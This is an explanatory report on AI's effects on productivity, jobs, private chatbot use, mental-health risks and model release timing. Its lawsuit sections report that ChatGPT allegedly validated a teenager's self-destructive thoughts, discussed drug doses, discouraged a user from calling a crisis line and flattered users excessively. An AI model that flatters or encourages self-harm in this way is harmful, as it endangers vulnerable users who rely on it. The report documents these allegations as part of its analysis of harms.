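The same McKinsey survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), is the broadest recent evidence on whether firms profit from AI. It collected answers from 1,719 people between May and June. Eighty percent said AI had made them personally more productive, but only 37% said it had contributed anything to their organisation's operating profit. That share was about the same as a year earlier, although more organisations had moved beyond trials. About 6% attributed at least 5% of operating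 profit to AI and called its effect significant.

These are opinions, and a large share come from top executives, who have reasons to defend their spending. They also don't measure the size of the gains, so a firm that reported a small profit last year counts the same this year even if that profit has tripled. Even so, the gap between personal and company gains is wide enough to need an explanation.

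*The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, argues that when firms adopt a technology with many uses, such as electricity or computers, measured productivity dips at first and rises later, in the shape of a J. Firms benefit only after they have redesigned their processes, retrained staff and often changed what they sell. This work takes time and money, but official statistics mostly don't count its results as output.

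Productivity statistics can understate the gains from AI while a firm is reorganising around it and overstate them later. Suppose 100 employees each produce one unit a month, and the firm assigns ten of them to reorganise its work around AI. It now produces 90 units with the same payroll, so measured productivity falls by 10%, although the ten are building something valuable. Two years later, all 100 are back at their usual jobs and produce 1.2 units each. Output rises from 90 to 120, an apparent gain of a third, but the true gain since the start is 20%.

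Computers followed roughly this course. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that by 2017 US productivity was about 16% higher than official figures showed, once they counted the hidden investment around hardware and software. The software company that He and colleagues studied fits the pattern on a small scale. Its developers needed about nine months of use to double their output. Gains were 44% in newer code and about 12% in code from before 2022, though the 12% figure was statistically uncertain. Tinkoff and colleagues found that the few firms with large profits from AI had redesigned their workflows far more often than the rest.

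The J-curve is hard to test in its early stage, because a technology that never pays off would produce the same flat figures. If the theory is right, firms that reorganised early should outperform similar firms that only bought subscriptions. The Census working paper finds better commercial performance among firms that use AI more broadly, but this may be because successful firms have more money to spend on new tools.

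### From single tasks to the whole economy

Economists use a simple formula to estimate how much faster tasks add to the whole economy:

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving

The formula for AI's effect on productivity follows from Hulten's theorem, which states that a small improvement in one part of the economy raises total factor productivity in proportion to that part's size. Total factor productivity is the amount an economy produces from given quantities of labour and capital. *AI Economics* (2026) breaks the formula into four factors: the share of tasks that AI can do, the share of those tasks where using AI is cost-effective, labour's share of costs, and the labour saved per task.

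The best-known estimate comes from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He took about 20% of tasks as exposed to AI and assumed that using it would pay in 23% of those within ten years. That leaves 4.6% of all tasks. From two early experiments he took an average labour saving of 27%, and labour made up 57% of costs, so the total cost saving was about 15%. The result is:

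4.6% × 15.4% = 0.71%

Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) pointed out that this gain, spread over the entire decade, is about 0.07% a year. Acemoglu considered even that too high because the experiments had tested easy tasks, and he lowered his estimate for the decade to less than 0.55%.

The result depends almost entirely on the inputs. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in the same year and got a very different forecast, according to the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*. The table below shows how the result changes if figures from 2025 and 2026 replace some of Acemoglu's. It assumes that AI is used in 41% of exposed tasks, because 41% of people use generative AI at work. This assumption is generous, since those people will not use it for every task.

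| Inputs | Exposed tasks | Share where AI is used | Labour's share of costs | Labour saved per task | Productivity gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's (2024) | 20% | 23% | 57% | 27% | 0.7% |
| Present use at work | 20% | 41% | 57% | 27% | 1.3% |
| Present use, saving based on commits | 20% | 41% | 57% | 64% | 3.0% |
| Present use, saving based on releases | 20% | 41% | 57% | 23% | 1.1% |
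| Present use, twice as many exposed tasks | 40% | 41% | 57% | 27% | 2.5% |

The commits and releases rows come from the same developers. Producing 2.8 times as many commits in the same time means 64% less labour for each, while producing 1.3 times as many releases means only 23% less. The estimated saving is therefore almost three times as large when the finished task is a commit rather than a release. Programmers are also among the workers whom AI helps most, so even the 23% saving may be too high for other occupations.

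Saved working time gives a rough check. A Danish study from 2023 and 2024, described below, found that chatbot users saved about 3% of their working hours. If 41% of workers save that much and labour makes up 57% of costs, the gain is again 0.7%. By this estimate, AI may already have delivered what Acemoglu expected over a decade, provided that people used the saved time for productive work. But 0.7% over four years is less than 0.2% a year, which would be nearly impossible to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

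National statistics are consistent with a gain of that size. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) concluded that AI has had a small effect on US productivity growth so far. They think the recent pickup in productivity probably reflects factors from before generative AI spread. They also found that prices have risen for memory chips and other parts that data centres need. The clearest effect on prices so far therefore comes from building AI, and it is an increase rather than the savings users hope for.

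### Jobs and wages

Denmark's official records of every worker's pay and hours make it a good place to look for effects on employees. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces and linked their answers to those records. The survey covered eleven occupations that AI could plausibly change, including teaching, accounting and programming. The researchers compared users with non-users before and after chatbots arrived, and workplaces that encouraged chatbots with those that did not. They found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%.

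A 3% time saving is too small to change salaries much, and employers passed on only a small part of the gain. The surveys date from late 2023 and 2024, when most people had chatbots and hardly anyone had agents, so they provide little evidence about tools that can finish a piece of work on their own.

The most prominent evidence of lost jobs comes from the United States. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with over 26 million US workers. They followed a fixed group of firms that together employed 3.5 to 5 million people from January 2021 to June 2026, and sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could do or speed up.

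Total employment in these firms grew by about 6% after November 2022, and by about 4% in the most exposed occupations, so there is no sign of general job losses. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the most exposed groups is now 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, and this shortfall has widened steadily from 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap. The shortfall arises mainly because firms hire fewer young people, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI more to replace tasks than to assist with them.

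Several other causes could have produced the same pattern. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Remote work may have made it harder to train beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations or account for remote work, and that it kept widening long after interest rates peaked. But the gap shrinks when they control for the education an occupation requires, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a weaker pattern than ADP's data. The researchers call their results early indicators and do not claim that AI caused the decline.

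Others doubt AI's role more strongly, including Iscenko and Millet (2026), who consider the diagnosis flawed. Tucker (2026) found that firms in exposed industries hired fewer young workers right after ChatGPT appeared, but some of these trends may have started earlier, according to a research note by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026). The same note cites Johnston and Makridis (2026), who found that employment grew in exposed sectors up to 2024. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that firms that adopted chatbots did not drive the fall in young people's employment, according to Social Europe.

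The timing also raises doubts about whether AI caused the early part of the decline. Young workers began to fall behind at the start of 2023, but late that year only 3% to 5% of US firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services, so few could have replaced beginners with it. Employers may have stopped hiring because they expected to need fewer people, but AI is a more plausible cause of the widening gap since 2025, when adoption was higher and agents could do more.

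Analyses in the autumn of 2026 did not settle whether AI had affected hiring and productivity. A Goldman Sachs note found that hiring had fallen more in sectors that use AI heavily, and the analyst Eric Basmajian found that productivity had risen faster in such sectors. Burn-Murdoch tested both claims in *هل بدأت أدلة تأثير الذكاء الاصطناعي على سوق العمل في الظهور؟*, a Financial Times column that the newspaper Al Bayan ran in Arabic. The link with hiring disappeared in more complete employment data. The remaining pattern was limited to technology, began in 2022 and largely faded in other countries and in sectors such as finance. Productivity in technology had risen because firms employed fewer people, while their output grew no faster than before. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that a Yale Budget Lab analysis of 14 October also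 found no clear link between AI use and employment.

Employers report few job cuts. In the Census working paper, 2% of firms had reduced employment because of AI. Among the small businesses that Goldman Sachs surveyed, 6% of AI users had cut jobs and 5% had added them. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but only about half that share reported an actual reduction in 2026. This year, 39% expect a reduction. In the Census paper, job cuts were more common at firms that had invested in AI and spread it across many functions, so the low overall figure may partly reflect how limited most firms' use of AI still is.

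### Slow diffusion or rapid transformation

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the main case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separate progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from adoption by people and organisations. Methods can improve within months, but a hospital or bank has to establish that a product is reliable, train its staff, and deal with regulation and liability. Factories similarly gained little when they first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came decades later, after owners rebuilt factories around many small motors and reorganised the work. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that the number of users can overstate how much people use AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

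Critics objected that adoption was the fastest in history and that AI, unlike electricity, might improve itself. Narayanan and Kapoor replied later in 2025 that "normal" did not mean small, since electricity and the internet were normal technologies too. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which they wrote with forecasters who expect very fast progress, both groups agreed that an AI able to do everything people can do would no longer be normal if companies deployed it soon. The two groups disagree about how close such a system is and how quickly the world would adopt it.

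The make-up of the economy may also limit AI's effect. AI could double productivity in manufacturing, law and banking, but these account for only about 20% of the US and British economies, according to The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026). Most people work in areas such as care, construction and hospitality, where AI can do less. Doubling productivity in the first group would therefore raise total output by "only 20 percent". Spread over ten years, that would still add about 1.8% a year, nearly doubling the current US growth rate. This sceptical argument is far more optimistic than Acemoglu's.

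Those who expect rapid transformation have a different product in mind. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that could join a company like a new hire. Firms already know how to assign work to a remote employee, whereas they had to rebuild factories for electric motors. Such an AI would therefore require firms to reorganise far less than a chatbot does, and it could spread quickly even if they had gained little from earlier tools.

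The other part of the case is that Acemoglu's formula covers savings on existing tasks but leaves out new discoveries. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this the most important omission, because even a modest change in how research is done could double productivity growth. If AI could also do AI research, each generation of models would help build the next, and capability might grow faster than any estimate based on today's tools allows.

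*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) sets out numerical scenarios for the United States economy in 2030. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth and hardly affects unemployment. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, the economy grows by 15% a year, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. The paper comes from an Anthropic institute, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has predicted growth of 10% to 15%. The scenarios show what would follow from an assumed pace of AI progress, but not which pace is likely.

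Most survey respondents expect an outcome between the extremes. In Korinek and colleagues' survey, the typical American adult's answers fit a middle scenario in which GDP rises 8% by 2030 and cognitive employment falls 4%. The Financial Times surveyed 94 economists in the autumn. UDN's *金融時報調查：未來10年AI帶動全球經濟 不致造成大規模失業* reports that 54% of them expected AI to raise growth and productivity significantly in many or nearly all G20 countries within ten years, and that the economists did not foresee mass unemployment.

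The disagreement is about whether AI can take over the steps that now delay the rest. In the formula for software, unlimited code raises output by only 26% because human work stays fixed. If AI does that work too, the limit disappears. Evidence from the company that He and colleagues studied supports both sides. Human reviewers became a bottleneck, as people who expect slow change predict, but the company moved much of the reviewing to AI within months. No comparable solution is apparent for customers, whose use of new apps did not grow, or for the old code in which AI helped little.

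More useful evidence for choosing between the two views would come from measures that are now low or flat and that should move differently depending on which view is right. User numbers, spending on data centres and AI test scores do not help, because they should rise under both views. A few more years of flat productivity figures would not settle the question either, because of the J-curve.

| Measure | Latest evidence | If change is slow | If change is rapid |
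|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of AI tools on software releases | +30%, against +180% for commits | The gap closes only as firms and customers adapt | Releases catch up within a few years as agents take over testing and review |
| Firms that report any profit from AI | 37%, unchanged in a year | Rises gradually, led by firms that reorganised | Rises fast, even at firms that reorganised little |
| Experienced workers in exposed occupations | No employment gap | They keep their jobs and increasingly supervise AI | The gap among the young spreads to older workers |
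| Effects outside technology and the United States | Weak or absent | Appear at different times, depending on law and custom | Appear in most office work at about the same time |
| AI's contribution to yearly US growth | Small | Less than half a point in 2030 | Several points by 2030 |

Employment among experienced workers is probably the most informative of these measures. High interest rates or a glut of graduates can explain why firms hire fewer beginners, but they would not explain it if firms in many countries and industries cut experienced workers whose work AI can do while output kept growing.

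## How free chatbots have changed private and social life

People mostly use ChatGPT outside paid work, where statistics on firms and jobs don't record it. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham et al., 2025) found that 73% of messages sent from personal accounts in June 2025 were unrelated to work, up from 53% a year earlier. The number of these non-work messages grew eightfold over that year, to 1.9 billion a day.

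### What people use chatbots for

Chatterji and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, drew a random sample of about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and took one message from each. A language model then sorted the messages by purpose and topic, so no researcher read them. The sample leaves out people who gave their age as under 18, anyone who wasn't logged in, and accounts paid for by companies or universities. It therefore mainly represents adults with personal accounts.

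In mid-2025, about 29% of messages to ChatGPT were requests for practical guidance, such as a lesson, a workout plan or how-to advice. Another 24% were requests for help with writing, mostly to edit, summarise or translate text the user supplied. A further 24% were requests for facts of the kind people look up with a search engine. Only 4.2% of messages over the whole period concerned programming, and 1.9% concerned relationships or personal reflection.

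The shift away from work came mainly from existing users changing their habits. The shift continued until at least December 2025, according to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026). Six months after signing up, users send 50% more messages a day and have tried twice as many kinds of task, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026).

Outside researchers cannot check these figures because OpenAI doesn't release the conversations. For a second study, also titled *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) instead paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their complete chat histories. The 202,590 conversations run from December 2022 to February 2026. Personal matters made up 55% to 64% of the conversations in each country, while work and coursework each made up about a fifth overall. The participants did small paid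 jobs online and many were students, so a sample of office workers would show more use for work.

OpenAI's categories are too broad to show some of the most common uses in these countries. Health was the largest topic in India and Brazil, and translation between Urdu and English was the largest in Pakistan. Nigerians often asked about current affairs, and religious questions were common in Nigeria and Pakistan.

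### Schoolwork and learning

About 10% of the messages Chatterji and colleagues classified were requests for teaching or tutoring. At June 2025 volume, that is roughly 270 million messages a day. Whether students learn from the answers depends heavily on how the chatbot responds when they ask for a solution.

In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested how GPT-4 affected learning among nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. During maths practice, one group used an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4, a second used a version that gave hints prepared with teachers and held back the solution, and a third had only books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutoring version by 127%. All the students then took an exam without AI. Those who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% worse than those who had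 practised without AI, because many had asked it for the answers. The students with the tutoring version did about as well as those who had practised without AI, so the hints prevented the harm but produced no clear lasting gain.

A World Bank trial in Nigeria, reported in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025), had a better result. The trial offered randomly chosen secondary school students a six-week after-school programme to practise English with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot under a teacher's guidance. Their test scores rose by 0.31 standard deviations, which would move an average student ahead of about 62% of the comparison group. The comparison group had no extra lessons, so some of the gain may come from the additional teaching time. The test also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI, which the programme taught.

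Both trials tested supervised sessions, but students at home decide for themselves how to use the chatbot. OpenAI now offers a Study Mode that resembles the tutoring version in the Turkish trial. It guides students through a problem with questions and explanations, and teenagers or their parents can schedule it to turn on automatically, according to Business Today's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens*. Students who are tempted to copy answers are probably less likely to choose it.

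### Health and personal advice

About 40 million people ask ChatGPT about healthcare every day, according to OpenAI figures from January 2026 cited in CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court* (2026). Bean, Payne and colleagues found in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025) that a model can do well on medical questions and still be of little use to a patient. They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked them what the condition might be and where to seek help. Some participants used one of three language models, and the rest used whatever source they normally would.

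When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions directly, the models identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models identified one in fewer than 35%, no better than people who used their usual sources. Participants often left out important details and did not always pick the right suggestion from several. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better follow-up questions. The participants were not actually ill, so they may have tried less hard than a worried patient would.

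Personal details distinguish a chatbot's advice from a search result. A researcher on Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's team read 400 conversations in which users mainly expressed themselves, and found that nearly all of them also contained a request. One user listed symptoms before asking what a newly prescribed medicine does. Another had paid a large sum to an online seller who then stopped replying, and asked what to do next. Because only one person read the conversations, without a formal coding scheme, the exercise provides examples but no reliable count.

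### Companionship and emotional dependence

Treating a chatbot as a companion looks much more common in surveys than in message counts. A 2025 study by the advocacy group Common Sense Media found that more than 70% of American teenagers had turned to chatbots for companionship and half used AI companions regularly, according to *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (Ortutay, 2026). But personal reflection and role play together make up only 2.4% of the messages that Chatterji and colleagues classified. The two figures are compatible because the first counts people and covers minors, while the second counts messages from adults and leaves out apps built for companionship. Even 1.9% of ChatGPT's messages came to about 50 million a day in June 2025.

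Emotional use seems to grow as people get used to the product. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared each person's first three active months with their last three. The proportion of conversations in which people mainly shared feelings, statements or reflections rose by 13.7 percentage points, with increases for 81% of users. This category is broader than companionship because it includes religious reflection and casual greetings.

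In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report the largest experiment on the emotional effects of chatbots, a joint project of OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each participant to use text or one of two voices, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

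Participants who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier at the end, depended on it more and socialised less with other people. The researchers did not assign the amount of time, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The features they did assign had smaller and mixed effects. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether people would have been better off without one. According to Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, a companion paper by Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) found that a small group of users accounts for most emotional use. An average over all users can therefore hide a serious effect on a few.

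### Effects on websites, news and forums

Requests for information rose from 14% to 24% of ChatGPT messages in the year to July 2025. Chatterji and colleagues consider this use a very close substitute for web search. A person who gets an answer in a chat has less reason to visit the site it came from or to ask someone else.

The clearest evidence that chatbots have reduced activity on public forums comes from Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared it with similar forums in Russian and Chinese, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where early versions of ChatGPT were less useful. Within six months of ChatGPT's launch, activity on Stack Overflow fell by about 25% relative to these forums. Programmers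 may well have got their answers faster, but an answer in a private chat helps only the person who asked, whereas a forum answer remains available to everyone, including companies that train language models.

Evidence on news and other websites is less direct. In *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*, the Pew Research Center (2025) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults for a month. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to a page with an AI summary and in 15% of visits to a page without one. Google shows summaries more often for some kinds of questions, so the summary may not explain the whole difference. Even part of that difference would be a serious loss for publishers that depend on advertising.

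### Benefits for people who could not pay

Official statistics miss most of the value of a free service, because they count what people spend. Economists instead ask people how much money they would accept to go without it. Chatterji and colleagues cite one such estimate, by Collis and Brynjolfsson (2025), that generative AI was worth at least $97 billion more to Americans in 2024 than they paid for it.

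Free chatbots may help most where a teacher, translator or doctor is expensive or far away. India, Brazil and Pakistan have far fewer doctors per person than rich countries do, and health is a leading topic of chatbot conversations in all three. In percentage terms, the number of ChatGPT users has grown fastest in countries with low incomes, life expectancy and schooling. More than half of all users now write mainly in a language other than English.

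A British patient with a free health service and a search engine gains little from a mediocre chatbot. Someone who would otherwise get no advice could benefit greatly from the same chatbot, or could act confidently on a wrong answer when they would otherwise have waited. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella did not check whether the answers in the conversations they studied were right, and neither trial above establishes how well people do when a chatbot is their only source of help. Access to a chatbot alone also does not guarantee that poorer students catch up, since better-prepared students may use it more effectively.

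### Rare harms among a billion users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates of how often users show signs of a mental health emergency. The last column below applies those rates to the current 1.2 billion weekly users, assuming the rates have not changed since October 2025.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People a week among 1.2 billion users |
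|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 840,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.8 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.8 million |

The message figure in the second row also includes less explicit signs of suicidal thoughts, and some people appear in more than one row.

A harm can be extremely unlikely for each user and still affect many people. Suppose ChatGPT responds dangerously to only one in a thousand of the people who show signs of suicidal planning:

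1.2 billion users × 0.15% × 0.1% = 1,800 people a week

A randomly chosen user has about a one in 670,000 chance of being one of them in a given week, so a company could test its chatbot on thousands of ordinary users and never see such a case. The number of cases also rises as the number of users grows. When OpenAI published its estimates, it had about 800 million weekly users, and The Decoder calculated that 1.2 million of them showed signs of suicidal planning. At the same rate, user growth since then would have added another 600,000.

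Something this rare is hard to measure. If OpenAI's software wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, it would raise 1.2 million false alarms a week, two-thirds of the total in the second row. The company acknowledges that it must accept some false alarms to avoid missing real cases.

The rates also do not measure harm done by ChatGPT. Many people have suicidal thoughts or psychotic episodes without ever using a chatbot, and some who do use one may have found help through it. To measure ChatGPT's effect, researchers would have to compare its users with similar people who don't use it.

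### The lawsuits over deaths

Dozens of private plaintiffs blame ChatGPT for suicides, mental health crises or acts of violence, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). In February 2026 a San Francisco court grouped twelve of these cases to proceed together. The request to group them described eight cases, five of which concerned the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

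The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine say that ChatGPT validated his most self-destructive thoughts, and they have published chat logs. OpenAI denies responsibility and attributes his death in whole or in part to his "misuse" of ChatGPT (Hindustan Times, *From murders to suicides*). In October 2026 the legal organisation Tech Justice Law (2026) filed three more suits. One concerns a 15-year-old whose family says he had no history of mental illness and came to believe through conversations with ChatGPT that death was freedom.

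That same month, eight American states sued OpenAI under consumer protection law. They allege the company misled users about ChatGPT's safety and made it agreeable in ways that reinforce dangerous beliefs. They want a court to order changes to the product, particularly for young users. OpenAI said it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them, according to Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*.

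Courts have yet to decide basic questions, including whether a chatbot is a product. American product liability law covers products but not services, and OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service". A court treated a chatbot as a product in an earlier case against Character.AI, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). In April 2026 a federal judge let a suit over a murder-suicide in Connecticut continue alongside a related state case, but his ruling did not address whether ChatGPT was to blame.

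Chat logs are evidence of what ChatGPT wrote, but not of what the person would have done without it. The number of lawsuits is also a poor measure of how common such deaths are, because some claims may fail and some families may never find the conversations or hire a lawyer.

### Free access and product design

Free access determines how many people, and which people, a chatbot's flaws can reach. Anyone with a phone, including young people, can use ChatGPT without approval from a doctor, teacher or parent. Nearly half of all messages from adults come from users under 26. If OpenAI served only its 100 million paying users and they showed signs of suicidal planning at the same rate, 150,000 people would show those signs each week instead of 1.8 million. But more than a billion people would lose ChatGPT's tutoring and advice.

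The best evidence that design determines how a chatbot behaves comes from cases in which the product changed for people who already had access to it. Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old, died in May 2025 after combining drugs and alcohol. According to his parents' lawsuit, ChatGPT at first refused to advise him on drug use, but began to discuss doses after OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024. The suit also alleges that ChatGPT stored details of his drug use in its memory and used them to personalise its suggestions.

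A Canadian mother gives a similar account of her daughter's suicide in *OpenAI sued by Canadian mother alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter’s suicide* (Hamit, 2026). She alleges that ChatGPT first referred her daughter to emergency services, but later discouraged her from calling a crisis line, after updates had made it sound more human. OpenAI called both deaths heartbreaking and said that the versions involved are no longer available. It had also withdrawn a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the update flattered users too much.

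OpenAI's tests, which don't depend on disputed facts, support the view that design matters. In a set of difficult conversations about mental health, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 met the company's standard in 27% of cases and the October version in 92%, with the same price and access. But OpenAI wrote the standard itself, and the clinicians who rated answers for it agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

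A company that funds a free chatbot through advertising has a reason to keep people talking, which may lead it to favour a warm tone and a long memory. These features also make a tutor more patient and advice more relevant, so removing them would make the chatbot less useful.

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens on free and paid personal plans on 18 August 2026. This version restricts content about self-harm, eating disorders and sex, blocks romantic conversations and does not claim to have feelings. Parents who link their account can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and manage its memory. They generally cannot read the conversations but may get an alert if there are signs of serious self-harm, according to Çanakcı (2026), in *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT version designed for teenagers*.

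Legislators have also begun to set rules for companion chatbots. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies that run them to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If a company knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours that they are not talking to a person and should take a break.

Such protections work only if the company can tell who is a minor. OpenAI estimates age from signals such as the kinds of questions a person asks, rather than verifying everyone's age, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches 'ChatGPT For Teens' With Stronger Safeguards* (2026). Teenagers misclassified as adults get the standard version, and adults misclassified as teenagers lose access to some legitimate content. Brendan Bouffard of the children's advocacy group Fairplay called the teen version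 a step in the right direction, but warned parents against a "false sense of safety" and doubted that it does enough about compulsive use and emotional dependence.

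## What decides when a model is released

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens almost four years after it opened ChatGPT to everyone. A developer could instead build such protections before launch, but it could always find more to test or repair. When to release the model depends on how much danger another day of work would remove and how much would be lost by waiting.

### Pressures on the release date

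Delaying a model's release costs a company sales. Anthropic took in about $184 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so a new model that raised its sales by 5% would bring in about $9 million a day. A company that delays a launch never recovers most of that money, because a model sells well for only a few months. A rival may also launch first and win customers who would otherwise have chosen the company's model.

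A strong new model also helps a company raise money. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, while it was seeking funding at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and two days before Anthropic's shares began trading, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its listing, as the software blog Tech Trenches pointed out. The timing alone doesn't prove that either company chose its release date with investors in mind.

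Other things can delay a release. Testers may find a fault or get around the safeguards too easily. A government may ask for time to examine the model. The company may also lack the processors to serve everyone who wants it. In February 2025, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had run out of processors, and the company at first gave GPT-4.5 only to its $200-a-month subscribers. A company with such a shortage loses fewer sales by waiting, because it could not have served some of those customers anyway.

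### A rule for choosing the date

A company that looks after its own interests should wait another day if:

fall in the expected harm it would bear itself > that day's lost revenue + (chance that a rival launches first that day × loss if it does)

Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability. The company bears part of it through lawsuits, fines, lost customers and a damaged reputation. The rest falls on other people, such as patients whose hospital is hacked with the model's help.

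The figures in this example are invented, except for the $9 million a day above. Releasing the model today would cause $4 billion of expected harm in total, and each day of testing and repair removes 3% of the remaining harm. There is a 1% chance each day that a rival launches first, which would cost the company $300 million. One day's delay therefore costs $9 million + $3 million = $12 million.

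If the company bears a fifth of the harm, the first day of waiting saves it 3% × $4 billion × 20% = $24 million, so it waits. The savings shrink as the harm falls. After 23 days, another day would save slightly less than $12 million, so the company releases the model.

| Share of the harm that the company bears | Days it waits | Expected harm left at release |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 76 | $0.4 billion |
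| 50% | 53 | $0.8 billion |
| 20% | 23 | $2.0 billion |
| 10% | 0 | $4.0 billion |

The best release date for society depends on all of the harm, including the harm the company doesn't bear. If a day's delay also costs society $12 million, that date is day 76, and a company that bears a fifth of the harm releases the model 53 days too early.

But waiting may cost society more than it costs the company, because many users would gain more from the model than they pay for it. If each day of delay cost society $60 million, society's best release date would also be day 23. In general, a company releases too early when it bears a smaller share of the harm than of the cost of waiting. Competition makes this more likely, because a company that waits may lose customers to a rival, which costs society little since those customers still get a model.

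The company will bear only a small share of the harm from the worst accidents, because its owners cannot lose more than the company is worth. The rule also needs care with larger repairs, because a fix that takes two weeks may remove no danger until it is finished. The company should therefore compare the benefit of the fix with the cost of the full two weeks.

### The race to be first

The rule treats a rival's launch as a matter of chance, but the rival is making the same calculation. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how such competitors affect each other when several teams race to build the first very powerful AI and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

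Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its project has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

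Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e to it. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the one case in n in which the team would have won anyway. At the equilibrium, where no team gains by changing its choice, the two effects are equal:

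s × e / µ = 1 / n, so s = µ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

With five teams, full enmity and µ = 2, every team chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the probability of disaster is 60%. With two teams, the safety level reaches 1 and the probability of disaster is zero.

If all capabilities are public, the most capable team wins. For a given level of enmity between the teams, e, its safety level depends only on its lead over the second team. The second team can overtake only by choosing a safety level lower than the leader's by more than that lead. Doing so isn't worthwhile as long as the leader's safety level is no higher than the lead divided by e, so the leader chooses exactly that level. With full enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.1, the leader accepts a 90% risk of disaster.

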